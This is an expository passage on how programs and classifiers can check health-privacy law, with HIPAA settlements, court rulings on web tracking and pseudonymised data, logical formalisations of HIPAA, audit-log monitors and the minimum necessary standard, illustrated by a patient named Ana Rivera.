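Even the subject's identity can be uncertain in a sentence like Ana's, because many people may share a name. In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that a few other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and within days ChatGPT began to write that name again.

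Some of the other names had a plausible reason to be on a list. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as having been imprisoned for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented an accusation of sexual harassment against him. Stopping the program from repeating such claims is a reasonable aim.

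A filter that matches the string "Brian Hood" can't distinguish the harmful use of the name from any other, so it can stop that use only by stopping them all. Another Brian Hood who asked for help with a job application would have had trouble getting a letter signed with his own name. The filter would also have stopped a correct account of the mayor's part in the bribery case.

More of the surrounding text would help. "The Australian mayor Brian Hood" identifies one man, which "Brian Hood" alone does not, and a language model that reads the whole answer could probably tell the mayor from the job applicant most of the time. It would find it harder to distinguish two patients called Ana Rivera at the same clinic, whose letters might differ only in a date of birth or a record number. To find out which patient had signed an authorisation, the filter would have to look up the number.

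### Records faxed to an employer

In September 2014, a staff member at a New York clinic for people with HIV and other chronic diseases faxed a patient's medical records to his employer. The patient had asked the clinic to send them to his personal post office box, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai St. Luke's agrees to $387k HIPAA settlement after 'careless' disclosure*. When HHS investigated his complaint, it found that the clinic had also faxed another patient's records to an office where that patient volunteered.

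St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center, which ran the clinic, paid $387,200 to settle the matter without admitting liability. HHS announced the settlement in May 2017, and its *Resolution Agreement* with the hospital describes both disclosures as impermissible and contrary to the patients' express instructions.

Sending the same pages to the first patient's own post office box would have been lawful. A content classifier on the clinic's fax line would have found names, HIV status and other sensitive details in either case. Blocking such pages would have stopped the unlawful fax, but it would also have stopped him and every other patient from getting their records by fax. Comparing the fax number with the patient's instructions would have caught the error without reading the records.

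HHS called the disclosures "egregious" because the records contained information about HIV, AIDS and mental health. The disclosures were unlawful because of who received the records, but the content made the mistake more serious. A classifier that detects especially sensitive material could therefore help decide which outgoing faxes should get an extra address check, even though it can't tell whether the address is right.

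The settlement's three-year corrective plan also focused on how the hospital sent information. The hospital had to revise its policies on disclosures by mail, fax and other electronic means and train staff on them every year. Staff had to certify in writing that they had read the policies and would follow them, or lose access to patient information. The hospital also had to investigate possible violations of the policies and report confirmed ones to HHS within 30 days.

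### The reason for a visit to a web page

In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*, a 2024 case about hospital websites, the disputed fact was the visitor's reason for opening a page. A hospital usually cannot learn that reason, whereas the clinic could at least have checked a fax number.

Many hospitals use outside companies' software to measure traffic on their public web pages. The software may pass on a visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, together with the page the visitor opened. In December 2022, HHS issued guidance that treated some of these combinations as protected health information, including an IP address linked to a visit to a public page about specific health conditions or health care providers. Two hospital associations and a regional health system sued.

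HHS revised the guidance in March 2024, while the case was under way. Under the new version, the combination would count as health information if the visit related to the individual's own health. Suppose Ana opens her clinic's public page on diabetes after getting her result, and a student opens the same page for an essay. The two entries in the traffic log could be identical apart from the IP address. On HHS's revised reading, only Ana's entry would be protected health information.

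The judge sided with the hospitals. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Opinion & Order* (2024), HHS's test made the status of the data depend on the visitor's reason for viewing the page, which is "unknowable" unless the page asks. The judge also thought the combination could at most support a guess about someone's health, since visitors may not have the condition they look up. In its *Final Judgment*, the court declared HHS's position on this combination unlawful because it exceeded the department's authority under HIPAA. The ruling did not affect the rest of the guidance, much of which the judge described as "legally and pragmatically sound".

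If HHS had won, a hospital could have asked visitors to such a page why they had come, but many would have found the question intrusive or answered carelessly. Without asking, the hospital could have been safe only by treating every visit as protected, which would have restricted harmless data from students along with data from patients. Similarly, the filter in the invented example blocked all 1,000 messages when misses were weighted heavily.

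The court's decision removed the problem in another way, by making the visitor's reason irrelevant under HIPAA for this combination of data. A program can therefore apply the law without knowing the reason. But Ana's visit now has no more protection under HIPAA than the student's, although hers may well reveal something about her health. Lawmakers and courts can lower the error floor by dropping a condition that nobody can check, but this may leave people whom the condition would have protected worse off.

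### Personal data for one holder and not for another

In European law, it can be similarly difficult to tell whether information is personal at all. The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Organisations often pseudonymise records by replacing names with codes and keeping the key to the codes elsewhere. If Ana's clinic sends a researcher the line "Patient 4471's blood test shows diabetes", the clinic can look up patient 4471, but the researcher may have no way to find out who that is.

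The EU Court of Justice considered such a transfer in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments after the bank's collapse in 2017. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had not told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them and found that Deloitte had received personal data. A lower EU court annulled that finding.

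The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), explains that pseudonymised data need not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may effectively prevent anyone other than the original holder from identifying the people in the data. The same file can therefore be personal data for the agency but not for the recipient.

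The agency still had to tell people where their comments might go. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this duty belongs to the relationship between the person and the organisation that collects the data, so a court must judge it from that organisation's point of view at the time of collection. The agency knew who had written the comments, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. Whether a file is personal depends on who holds it, what else they can match it with, and which legal duty is at issue.

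A classifier could help with one part of the test, because it can often recognise that a comment expresses an opinion. The court decided that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, with no need for further inquiry into its content, purpose or effects. But the classifier can't tell from the comment whether the reader has the key to the codes.

The case was about a regulation for EU institutions, but it soon affected the debate over the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would add a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that, under this paragraph, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The Commission said it was taking the *SRB* ruling into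 account, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European data protection authorities objected, and the head of the EDPS warned that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states have so far taken the authorities' side. A draft from February 2026 dropped the new definition. A majority of delegations supported the deletion, according to a note written for an April meeting by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026), the EU's board of national data protection authorities would give technical and legal advice so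 that organisations interpret the techniques consistently.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position. Its members presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The campaign group noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking* of the members. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council and the Commission. As of early December 2026, the GDPR's definition is unchanged.

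The question is no easier for a filter under the old wording, because the *SRB* ruling interprets the existing definition for EU institutions, and under that definition the answer already depends on who holds the data. Before the clinic treats the line about patient 4471 as anonymous to the researcher, someone has to find out whether the researcher could obtain the key or match the line with another source, such as a list of the clinic's appointments on 3 March.

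## How much of HIPAA a program can check

Many of the facts a message leaves out are in the clinic's own records. The appointment system shows who is treating Ana Rivera, the staff directory lists roles, and a file holds signed authorisations. To use these records, a program also needs the law in a form it can evaluate. By 2010 computer scientists had translated into formal logic the parts of the HIPAA Privacy Rule that govern sending information. Their translation makes it possible to count how many of the law's conditions a program can check and how many need a person.

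### Norms as formulas

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of Nissenbaum's theory in temporal logic, which deals with statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "if", temporal logic has operators such as "at some earlier time", "at every later time" and "since". The statement "Ana has not revoked her authorisation since she signed it" needs the "since" operator. In privacy law, the sequence is a history of actions, mostly messages sent from one party to another.

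The logic has two types of norm. A positive norm says that a flow may occur if some condition holds, as when HIPAA permits disclosures for treatment. A negative norm says that a flow may occur only if some condition holds. HIPAA's demand for the patient's authorisation before a disclosure of psychotherapy notes is negative, apart from a few exceptions. A flow is lawful if at least one positive norm permits it and it respects every negative norm:

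lawful = (P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …) and (N₁ and N₂ and N₃ …)

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, summarise how positive and negative norms differ in form. Let A describe the parties and the information, and let B be a condition on past or future events. A positive norm has the form "A and B", and a negative norm has the form "if A, then B". The difference matters because most norms are irrelevant to most flows. When the clinic sends Ana's blood test to her specialist, the norm about psychotherapy notes should not block the message. Written as "if the message contains psychotherapy notes, then the patient has authorised it", the norm is true of a blood test because the "if" part is false.

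B can concern the past, the future or both. For instance, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) forbids a financial institution from disclosing personal information unless it "provides or has provided" a notice to the consumer. The blog post *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (2007) quotes this clause as an example of what the new logic could express.

The 2006 logic could not represent the purpose of a disclosure, although HIPAA depends on purposes throughout. It could put events in order but not measure the time between them, so it could not express "within 30 days". According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), enforcement was also limited to propositional logic, which is simpler than the logic used to write the norms. Propositional logic cannot express general statements about every patient or every message.

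### One clause, and Ana's five flows

*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) filled these gaps with a richer logic called PrivacyLFP, which adds purposes, clock times and a way to handle laws that refer to themselves. The paper used it to translate all of HIPAA's requirements about sending information, which came to 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. HIPAA has so many positive norms because it generally forbids whatever it doesn't list. GLBA takes the opposite approach, and its translation has no explicit positive norms.

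An exception to a negative norm offers another way to comply, so the formula joins it to the norm with "or". For example, a therapist who wrote psychotherapy notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. The formula uses "and" for an exception to a positive norm, because the exception narrows the permission. A hospital may report suspected domestic violence, for instance, but only if it informs the victim.

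Section 164.506(c)(2) of the regulations, which covers Ana's specialist, permits disclosures for the treatment activities of a health care provider. In PrivacyLFP, it becomes a positive norm with four conditions. The sender is p₁, the recipient p₂, the patient q, the type of information t and the purpose u:

activerole(p₁, covered-entity)
and activerole(p₂, provider(q))
and t is a kind of protected health information
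and u is a kind of treatment by p₂

"Active" means the person is acting in that role at the time, since one person can have several roles. The last two conditions use hierarchies, so a blood test result counts as health information and giving a blood test counts as treatment.

The translation also involves a legal choice. The regulation refers to "a health care provider", while the formula requires a provider who is treating q. A paediatrician who needs Ana's result to treat Ana's daughter would not meet that requirement, though the regulation's wording seems to allow the disclosure. Even a program that applies the formula perfectly would follow this narrower reading, so a lawyer needs to check the translation before a clinic relies on it.

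The formulas for Ana's five flows share the conditions on the sender and the information type, and differ in the rest:

| Recipient | Further conditions for a lawful flow |
|---|---|
| Specialist | Dr Osei is active as Ana's provider, and the purpose is treatment |
| Ana | The recipient is the subject |
| Insurer | The recipient is active as Ana's health plan, the purpose is payment, and the message respects the minimum necessary standard |
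| Employer, without authorisation | No positive norm is true |
| Employer, with authorisation | Ana has signed a valid authorisation for this disclosure and has not revoked it since |

*GoldCoin* (2024) encodes a very similar flow, in which a doctor sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor to plan treatment, and classifies it as permitted.

### Checking a policy against an incomplete log

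A formula is useful for enforcement only if a program can check whether its conditions are true. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives a procedure for checking them using an audit log, an organisation's record of messages, roles, consents and other events.

Predicates, the basic terms such as "sends" or "is a doctor of", are either objective or subjective. A program can decide an objective predicate from the log or by calculation, while a subjective one needs a person. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects that a crime was the cause, and a program can't tell from the log whether the hospital has that suspicion. Whether a free-text letter contains a diagnosis also counts as subjective, even though it isn't a matter of opinion, because the procedure can't read the letter.

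Each atomic condition, meaning a predicate applied to particular people, messages and times, is true, false or unknown. It can be unknown because it needs judgement, concerns the future, or depends on a record that is in another system or missing from the log.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Find every case in the log to which the policy applies, such as every message that carries health information.
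2. For each case, replace the conditions that the log settles with "true" or "false", and leave the unknown ones as they are.
3. Simplify. "False and X" becomes false whatever X is, and "true or X" becomes true. "True and X" becomes X.
4. Return what remains, together with the original policy for cases that have not yet come up.

The program runs again on the remainder whenever the log grows or a person answers a question. Garg and colleagues proved that each run finishes, that the remainder is equivalent to the original policy given what is in the log, and that it contains no condition the program could have settled from the log.

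The first and technically hardest step was handling policies that begin with a phrase like "for every message", which covers infinitely many possible messages, more than a program can try. The procedure therefore requires every such phrase to include a restriction that limits it to cases the program can find in the log, such as "for every message that the clinic sent". Of HIPAA's 84 clauses about sending information, 81 meet this requirement as written. The other three meet it once part of each is treated as a single subjective predicate.

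Under a simplified policy that Garg and colleagues use, an organisation may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. Suppose the clinic's log has four entries, and staff have tagged each message as containing Ana's test result.

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The clinic sends message A to Dr Osei, who is Ana's doctor, with the purpose "diabetes review" |
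| 2 | The clinic sends message B to Ana's employer, with the purpose "staffing" |
| 4 | Ana consents to the clinic sending the result to her employer |
| 5 | The clinic sends message C to her employer, with the same words and purpose as B |

For message A, the log shows that Dr Osei is Ana's doctor and that Ana had not consented by day 1. Whether a diabetes review is a kind of treatment is a subjective predicate in this system, so its value is unknown. The policy for A therefore becomes "(true and unknown) or false", which simplifies to that one predicate, and a person has to decide whether it is true.

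For message B, the first half of the policy is false whatever "staffing" means, because the employer is not Ana's doctor. The second half is also false, because Ana had not consented by day 2. The program therefore reports a violation without human help, even though one of the conditions is subjective. Message C has the same text and recipient as B, but it passes because Ana consented on day 4.

The result for B depends on the log being complete. If the clinic has paper consent forms that nobody has entered, the program should treat consent as unknown and return a question, not a violation. The sample policy requires only that Ana consented at some earlier time, so a message on day 7 would pass even if she revoked her consent on day 6. A realistic version needs the "since" operator to require that she has not revoked her consent since giving it.

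### The count for HIPAA

Garg and colleagues counted 881 atomic conditions in the 84 clauses. A program could check only about a third of them, because 303 are objective and 578 are subjective. Only one clause has no subjective conditions.

Organisations can change how they work so that programs can check more. DeYoung and colleagues give the example of a bank that must send each customer an annual privacy notice. If the bank's lawyers approve a standard notice, a program need only check that it was sent. Similarly, a hospital can give its information desk access only to the patient directory and have it answer only directory inquiries, so that the purpose of every disclosure from the desk is known in advance. Garg and colleagues estimate that with a modest effort of this kind, mainly on standard message formats, programs could decide 402 of the 578 subjective conditions. That would leave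 176 for people, and programs could then decide 80% of all conditions.

| Share of a clause's conditions that a program could settle | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| 25% to 45% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The last row is less discouraging than it looks, since five of those six clauses have only one condition each.

The clauses that bear most directly on Ana's lawful flows do fairly well:

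| Flow | Clause | Conditions | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the specialist, for treatment | 164.506(c)(2) | 4 | 1 |
| To Ana | 164.502(a)(1)(i) | 4 | 0 |
| To the insurer, for payment | 164.506(c)(3) | 5 | 1 |
| To the insurer, minimum necessary | 164.502(b)(1) | 3 | 1 |
| To the employer, with authorisation | 164.502(a)(1)(iv) | 41 | 0 |

The authorised disclosure to her employer has by far the most conditions, but a program could check all of them. This is probably because most concern the form itself, such as whether it has a signature and an expiry date, and a standard electronic form would supply that information. The treatment clause has only four conditions, and a program could check three of them. The remaining one is presumably the purpose of the disclosure, which a form can record but not verify.

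The unauthorised disclosure to the employer is missing from this table because no single clause decides it. A program can permit a flow if it finds one positive norm that is true and no negative norm that forbids the flow. To show that a flow is unlawful for lack of permission, it has to find every positive norm false. Most are immediately false here, since the employer is not a doctor, a court or the police. But HIPAA also permits a disclosure that the clinic believes in good faith is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat, if the recipient is able to help prevent it. An employer could in principle be such a recipient, and a person has to judge four of the six conditions in that clause. A program that applied the formula strictly would therefore ask about threats for every message to an employer. A clinic would sensibly block such messages unless a member of staff records a good-faith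 belief that the disclosure is necessary, but this policy is the clinic's choice and not part of the formula.

### What the count leaves out

The count treats every clause alike, although a hospital may rely on the treatment clause thousands of times a day and on the clause about protecting the president hardly ever. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 disclosures are for treatment. A program could settle three of the treatment clause's four conditions each time, but people would still have to judge the fourth 900 times. If the clinic redesigned its referral system so that staff could use it only for treatment, nearly all of those judgments would become unnecessary, though only one condition in the law would have become checkable by a program. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate assessment would need real data on how often each clause applies.

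Five long clauses, three about authorisations and two about patients' requests for their records, contain 314 of the 881 conditions, more than a third. Without them, the share of conditions that programs could settle falls from 80% to about 73%.

The share of conditions settled also doesn't measure the share of cases settled. A single false condition can decide a case, as with message B, while a clause with 40 of its 41 conditions settled may still have no answer. The remaining conditions take very different amounts of work. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that an organisation could enforce 47 of the 84 clauses with little or no checking by trained non-expert staff. The other 37 need substantial work by medical or legal experts, for example because they depend on professional judgement or on other laws.

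All these figures are the researchers' own estimates from the text of the law as it stood around 2010, published before they had built the system or run it on a hospital's logs. They are still good evidence that HIPAA depends far too much on judgement for a program to enforce alone, but that a program with good records could take over most of the routine checking.

### Where a classifier fits in

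According to DeYoung and colleagues, every HIPAA clause in their translation depends on what the message contains. They saw no way to define this predicate for free text and left it to people. A content classifier can now do much of that work, so an organisation may not need to put every message into a standard format. The other conditions have to come from elsewhere:

| Condition | Example | Likely source |
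|---|---|---|
| Information type and subject | The message contains Ana's test result | Content classifier, or a form with fixed fields |
| Role | Dr Osei is treating Ana | Appointment and staff records |
| Past event | Ana has authorised the disclosure and has not revoked it | Register of authorisations |
| Deadline | No more than 30 days have passed since her request | Clock and log |
| Purpose | The disclosure is for treatment | The sender's label or the design of the system, with human checks |
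| Belief | The hospital suspects that a crime caused a death | A person |

The classifier takes up only one row of the table, but its errors can stop the program from checking the rest of the law. The translated law has the form "if the message contains health information about someone, then one positive norm and all the negative norms must hold". If the classifier wrongly reports that a message has no health information, the "if" part is false and the message passes without any further check. A false alarm does much less harm, because the program then looks up the roles and authorisations and may well approve the message. The classifier should therefore favour recall over precision, even if it would flag far too many messages as a stand-alone filter.

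The procedure also assumes that a condition, once true or false, never changes. That is reasonable for a log entry about a past event, but not for a classifier's guess. An operator could enter only the classifier's confident verdicts as true or false and the rest as unknown, so that doubtful messages go to a person. The classifier can also check the tags that senders add to messages, since Garg and colleagues warn that these may not match the contents. If a clerk has tagged a letter as a supply order but the classifier finds a diagnosis in it, someone should look at the letter before it goes out.

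### Earlier consent and later duties

Many organisations already run data leakage prevention systems, which scan outgoing messages for sensitive content. In *VACCINE*, Shvartzshnaider, Pavlinovic and colleagues (2019) observe that these systems rely on the form of the text and cannot enforce policies that depend on previous events. For example, only the consent on day 4 distinguishes message B from message C.

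A program with a memory can do better, and the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out how much better in 2000. He considered programs that watch another system step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. These "execution monitors" include firewalls and most access controls. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "a certain bad thing never happens". A policy of this kind has to meet three requirements:

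- Each history is acceptable or unacceptable on its own, without comparison with other histories that might have happened.
- Nothing that happens later can make an unacceptable history acceptable.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

"Never send Ana's result to her employer without an unrevoked authorisation" meets all three. The monitor needs to store only whether an authorisation is in force. Similarly, the monitor in one of Schneider's examples stores whether a program has read a file and, if so, blocks it from sending messages. Filters that miss earlier consent therefore do so because they treat each message as new, and a clinic can fix this by connecting the filter to its records.

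Duties that fall due later are harder to check. If the clinic has to give Ana her records "eventually", no monitor can report a violation, because the clinic might still comply tomorrow. But if the clinic has 30 days, a monitor can report a violation once they pass without a reply. Schneider makes the same point about access to computer resources, where a maximum waiting time turns a promise of eventual access into a safety property.

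But a program that can detect a missed deadline can't necessarily prevent it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can block an outgoing fax, but it can only observe the passing of day 30, and stopping the system won't get Ana her records. For deadlines, the useful tools are reminders and an alert to a manager while there is still time to act.

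Some of HIPAA's later duties have no fixed deadline. A hospital that lists an unconscious patient in its directory must give the patient a chance to object as soon as practicable, and a person has to judge when that is.

Garg and colleagues designed their procedure mainly to check compliance after the fact, and it leaves a duty pending until it has enough information to evaluate it. In one example, the policy requires a reply at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. Alice requests her medical record on day 3, and the first run returns a pending duty to reply by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The second run confirms the date, Bob's role and the recipient, and leaves three questions for an auditor: whether the message contained her record, and whether a reply was infeasible on day 3 and on day 7, the two earlier times in the log. A filter that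 looked only at Bob's message would have no basis for flagging the eight days before it.

In Schneider's theory, when several monitors run one after another, a message must satisfy all of them. A clinic could therefore give each of HIPAA's negative norms its own monitor, because those norms all have to hold. A single program has to check the 58 positive norms together, because a message needs to satisfy only one of them. If each had its own monitor, a message to Dr Osei would pass the one for treatment and then fail the one for court orders.

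### Disclosure by combination

Two messages that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose the clinic sends Ana's employer a monthly count of its staff who have diabetes, without names. The count is four in March and five in April. If the employer learns that Ana was the only employee tested between the two counts, the increase reveals that she has diabetes.

A monitor that keeps the earlier count could catch some of these cases, for instance by withholding a new count that differs from the last by only one. It would also withhold many harmless counts, since it has no record of what the employer knows. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter policy than the one intended, but it then stops some acceptable actions or, in the extreme case, all actions.

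Remembering past messages does not always help. Suppose employees have authorised the clinic to tell their employer when a diabetes test is clear, and the clinic sends nothing otherwise. The employer receives notes about everyone tested except Ana and infers that her test was not clear, because the clinic would have sent a note if it had been. The monitor has no message to block, and the log contains only lawful disclosures. Schneider's first requirement rules out policies against this kind of leak, since detecting one means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The clinic can solve the problem only by changing its practice, for example by sending no such notes about anyone.

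Chains of disclosures between organisations can have a similar effect, and DeYoung and colleagues found an example while translating GLBA. Under that law, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another unaffiliated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The rule defines one lawful disclosure in terms of another, which is why PrivacyLFP needed a way to handle self-reference. As written, the rule covers only companies that received the data from a financial institution. If a bank sends data to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B, then B can send it to company C without meeting the condition. DeYoung and colleagues consider this a loophole and propose extending the rule to all data that originated at a financial institution. A program enforcing their version would need a record of where the data came from, which the text of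 the last message may not contain.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems will make such chains more common. It calls a privacy harm "compositional" when each step is lawful, each step is necessary for the harm, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information. In its example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor discusses a fear of relapse with a chatbot that has memory turned on, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

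The case is hypothetical, and a court might well find fault with one of the steps. KC and colleagues accept that the GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes address part of the problem. But the example identifies a difficulty that better logs at any one company would not remove, because the chatbot's operator has the conversation about cancer, the insurer has the risk rating, and neither has a record of the whole chain. A filter that searched the form for a diagnosis would find nothing to block.

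## Purpose and the "minimum necessary" standard

When Ana Rivera's insurer asks about her blood test, the clinic can confirm from its records that the insurer is her health plan and that a claim is open. It still has to decide how much of her file to send. Section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule requires the clinic to make "reasonable efforts" to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. This duty covers the clinic's uses, its disclosures, and its requests to other covered entities.

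eCFR's *Security and Privacy* lists six exceptions. The standard does not apply to:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or a provider's requests for treatment;
- uses or disclosures made to the patient;
- uses and disclosures under the patient's authorisation;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
- uses and disclosures that other laws require;
- uses and disclosures that HIPAA's own regulations require, such as the mandatory fields in an electronic claim.

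The treatment exception covers information that one provider sends to another, but not records that a hospital's own staff look up.

### Policies, protocols and individual review

Section 164.514(d) requires an organisation to make many of the decisions under the standard in advance. For internal use, the clinic must identify which staff need access, to which categories of information and on what conditions. It must then make reasonable efforts to keep them within those limits, but nobody has to review each use. A receptionist might see appointments and insurance details but not test results. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* allows a hospital to give the doctors and nurses who treat patients access to the entire record, as long as its policy says so explicitly and gives a justification.

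The regulation treats routine disclosures differently from others. If insurers send the clinic the same kind of query every week, the clinic can write a standard protocol listing what to send, and a program can apply the list. For an unusual request, the clinic must have criteria for limiting the disclosure and must review the request individually. Where the standard applies, the clinic may not release an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify why the whole record is necessary.

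The clinic can sometimes rely on the requester's view of what is necessary, if that is reasonable under the circumstances. According to eCFR, this applies to four kinds of requester:

- a public official who states that the request is for the minimum necessary;
- another covered entity;
- a professional who works for the clinic, as staff or as a business associate, and makes the same statement;
- a researcher with the required documents.

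Ana's insurer is a covered entity, so the clinic may usually treat its request as the minimum necessary. The insurer has its own duty to ask only for what it needs. But if it asked for Ana's whole chart to settle a claim for one blood test, the clinic could hardly claim that relying on the request was reasonable.

As of July 2026, section 164.514 had not been amended since June 2013. It assigns access to "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce and has no separate provision for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. The standard has caused uncertainty even for human staff. NCVHS (2016), the committee that advises HHS on health data, asked the department for new guidance on several points, including when a violation of the standard counts as a breach that an organisation must report.

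### One record, three requests

Suppose Ana's file has six entries, and the clinic receives three requests. Her insurer asks the clinic to confirm that the blood test took place and to explain why the doctor ordered it. A disability insurer asks for evidence that Ana can no longer do her job, and encloses an authorisation for "records of my diabetes and its effect on my work since 1 March". Dr Osei, the specialist, asks for whatever will help him treat her.

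| Entry in Ana's file | Billing query | Disability claim | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: thirst and weight loss, blood test ordered | Send | Send | Send |
| 3 March: blood test carried out | Send | Send | Send |
| 3 March: result shows diabetes | Leave out | Send | Send |
| June: numb feet from diabetes, cannot stand for long | Leave out | Send | Send |
| Prescription for an antidepressant | Leave out | Leave out | Send |
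| 2019: sprained wrist | Leave out | Leave out | Permitted, but of little use |

Each column has a different legal basis. The minimum necessary standard applies to the billing query, and the insurer can check this claim without learning the result. The standard does not apply to the disability claim because Ana has signed an authorisation, and the clinic must follow the description in it. It does not apply to the referral either, so what to send depends on what Dr Osei needs as a clinician. He may want to know about the antidepressant because some antidepressants affect blood sugar.

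Whether an entry is necessary depends on the purpose of the request. If Ana later claims for a glucose meter, the same insurer may well need the result that the clinic left out of its first reply. If the disability form had covered "my complete medical record", the clinic could have sent all six entries. The exception for authorisations therefore leaves it to whoever drafts the form to limit the disclosure, and the drafter is often the company that wants the records.

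Necessity also depends on what else is in the extract. If either the laboratory result or a doctor's letter would prove that Ana has diabetes, the disability insurer needs only one of them. A program that checked each document separately would classify both as unnecessary, because the insurer could rely on the other, and might leave out both. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, handles this by allowing several minimum sets for the same task. An item belongs to a set only if removing it would prevent the agent from completing the task correctly.

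The minimum also depends on the reader's ability. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looked for the least personal information a prompt could contain while still getting a useful answer from a given language model. More capable models needed less. Similarly, an experienced claims reviewer might need fewer pages from a clinic than a new one would, so even a purpose as specific as "payment of this claim" doesn't set a single minimum.

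Sending too little can do harm, which is a good reason to exempt treatment from the standard. In an example from *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026), a treating specialist wants to check a patient's drugs for interactions. The system releases prescriptions, allergies and heart diagnoses but blocks a diagnosis of depression, a psychiatric session note and a bill. The paper concedes that strict minimisation can remove context that a competent reader needs, and that the "smallest sufficient" extract is only as good as the definition of the need. The block may also fail to hide the depression, since the specialist can guess it if the prescriptions include an antidepressant.

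### Purpose as the plan behind an action

The clinic has to know the purpose of the request to choose the right column of the table. Tschantz, Datta and Wing worked out what it means for an action to be "for" a purpose, and when an auditor could tell, in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011). On their account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds. A doctor who sends an X-ray away for analysis does so for diagnosis even if the analysis is inconclusive.

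The action need not be strictly necessary either. If a doctor has to consult one of two equally good specialists, neither referral is necessary, because the other would do. Tschantz and colleagues use a weaker test, non-redundancy. An action is redundant, and so not for the purpose, if the rest of the sequence the doctor chose would achieve that purpose equally well without it.

In their main example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The doctor takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to the practice with the medical record. HIPAA permits this for treatment, but the doctor also profits from the referral.

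The auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe planning when outcomes are uncertain. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a number (the "reward") for how well each action serves the purpose. A plan's value is the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

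In the example, a diagnosis earns a reward of 12, and there is a 90% chance that the X-ray alone is enough to make one. If it is, the doctor can make the diagnosis at the next step, for a value of 12γ, or send the record to the practice first, for 12γ². With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the values are 10.8 and 9.72, so a doctor who cared only about treatment would not send the record. In the other 10% of cases, the X-ray is not enough and the practice's analysis has an 80% chance of producing a diagnosis, so the best plan for treatment is to send the record.

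The auditor compares the log with what someone planning only for treatment could have done. If the log records that the X-ray was clear and the doctor still sent it, no such plan fits, and the auditor has found a violation. Sending an unclear X-ray fits a plan for treatment, but it fits a plan for profit equally well, since the practice earns money from every referral. Tschantz and colleagues write that the doctor then has "tenable deniability", and they consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed a rule allowing an action only for a given purpose.

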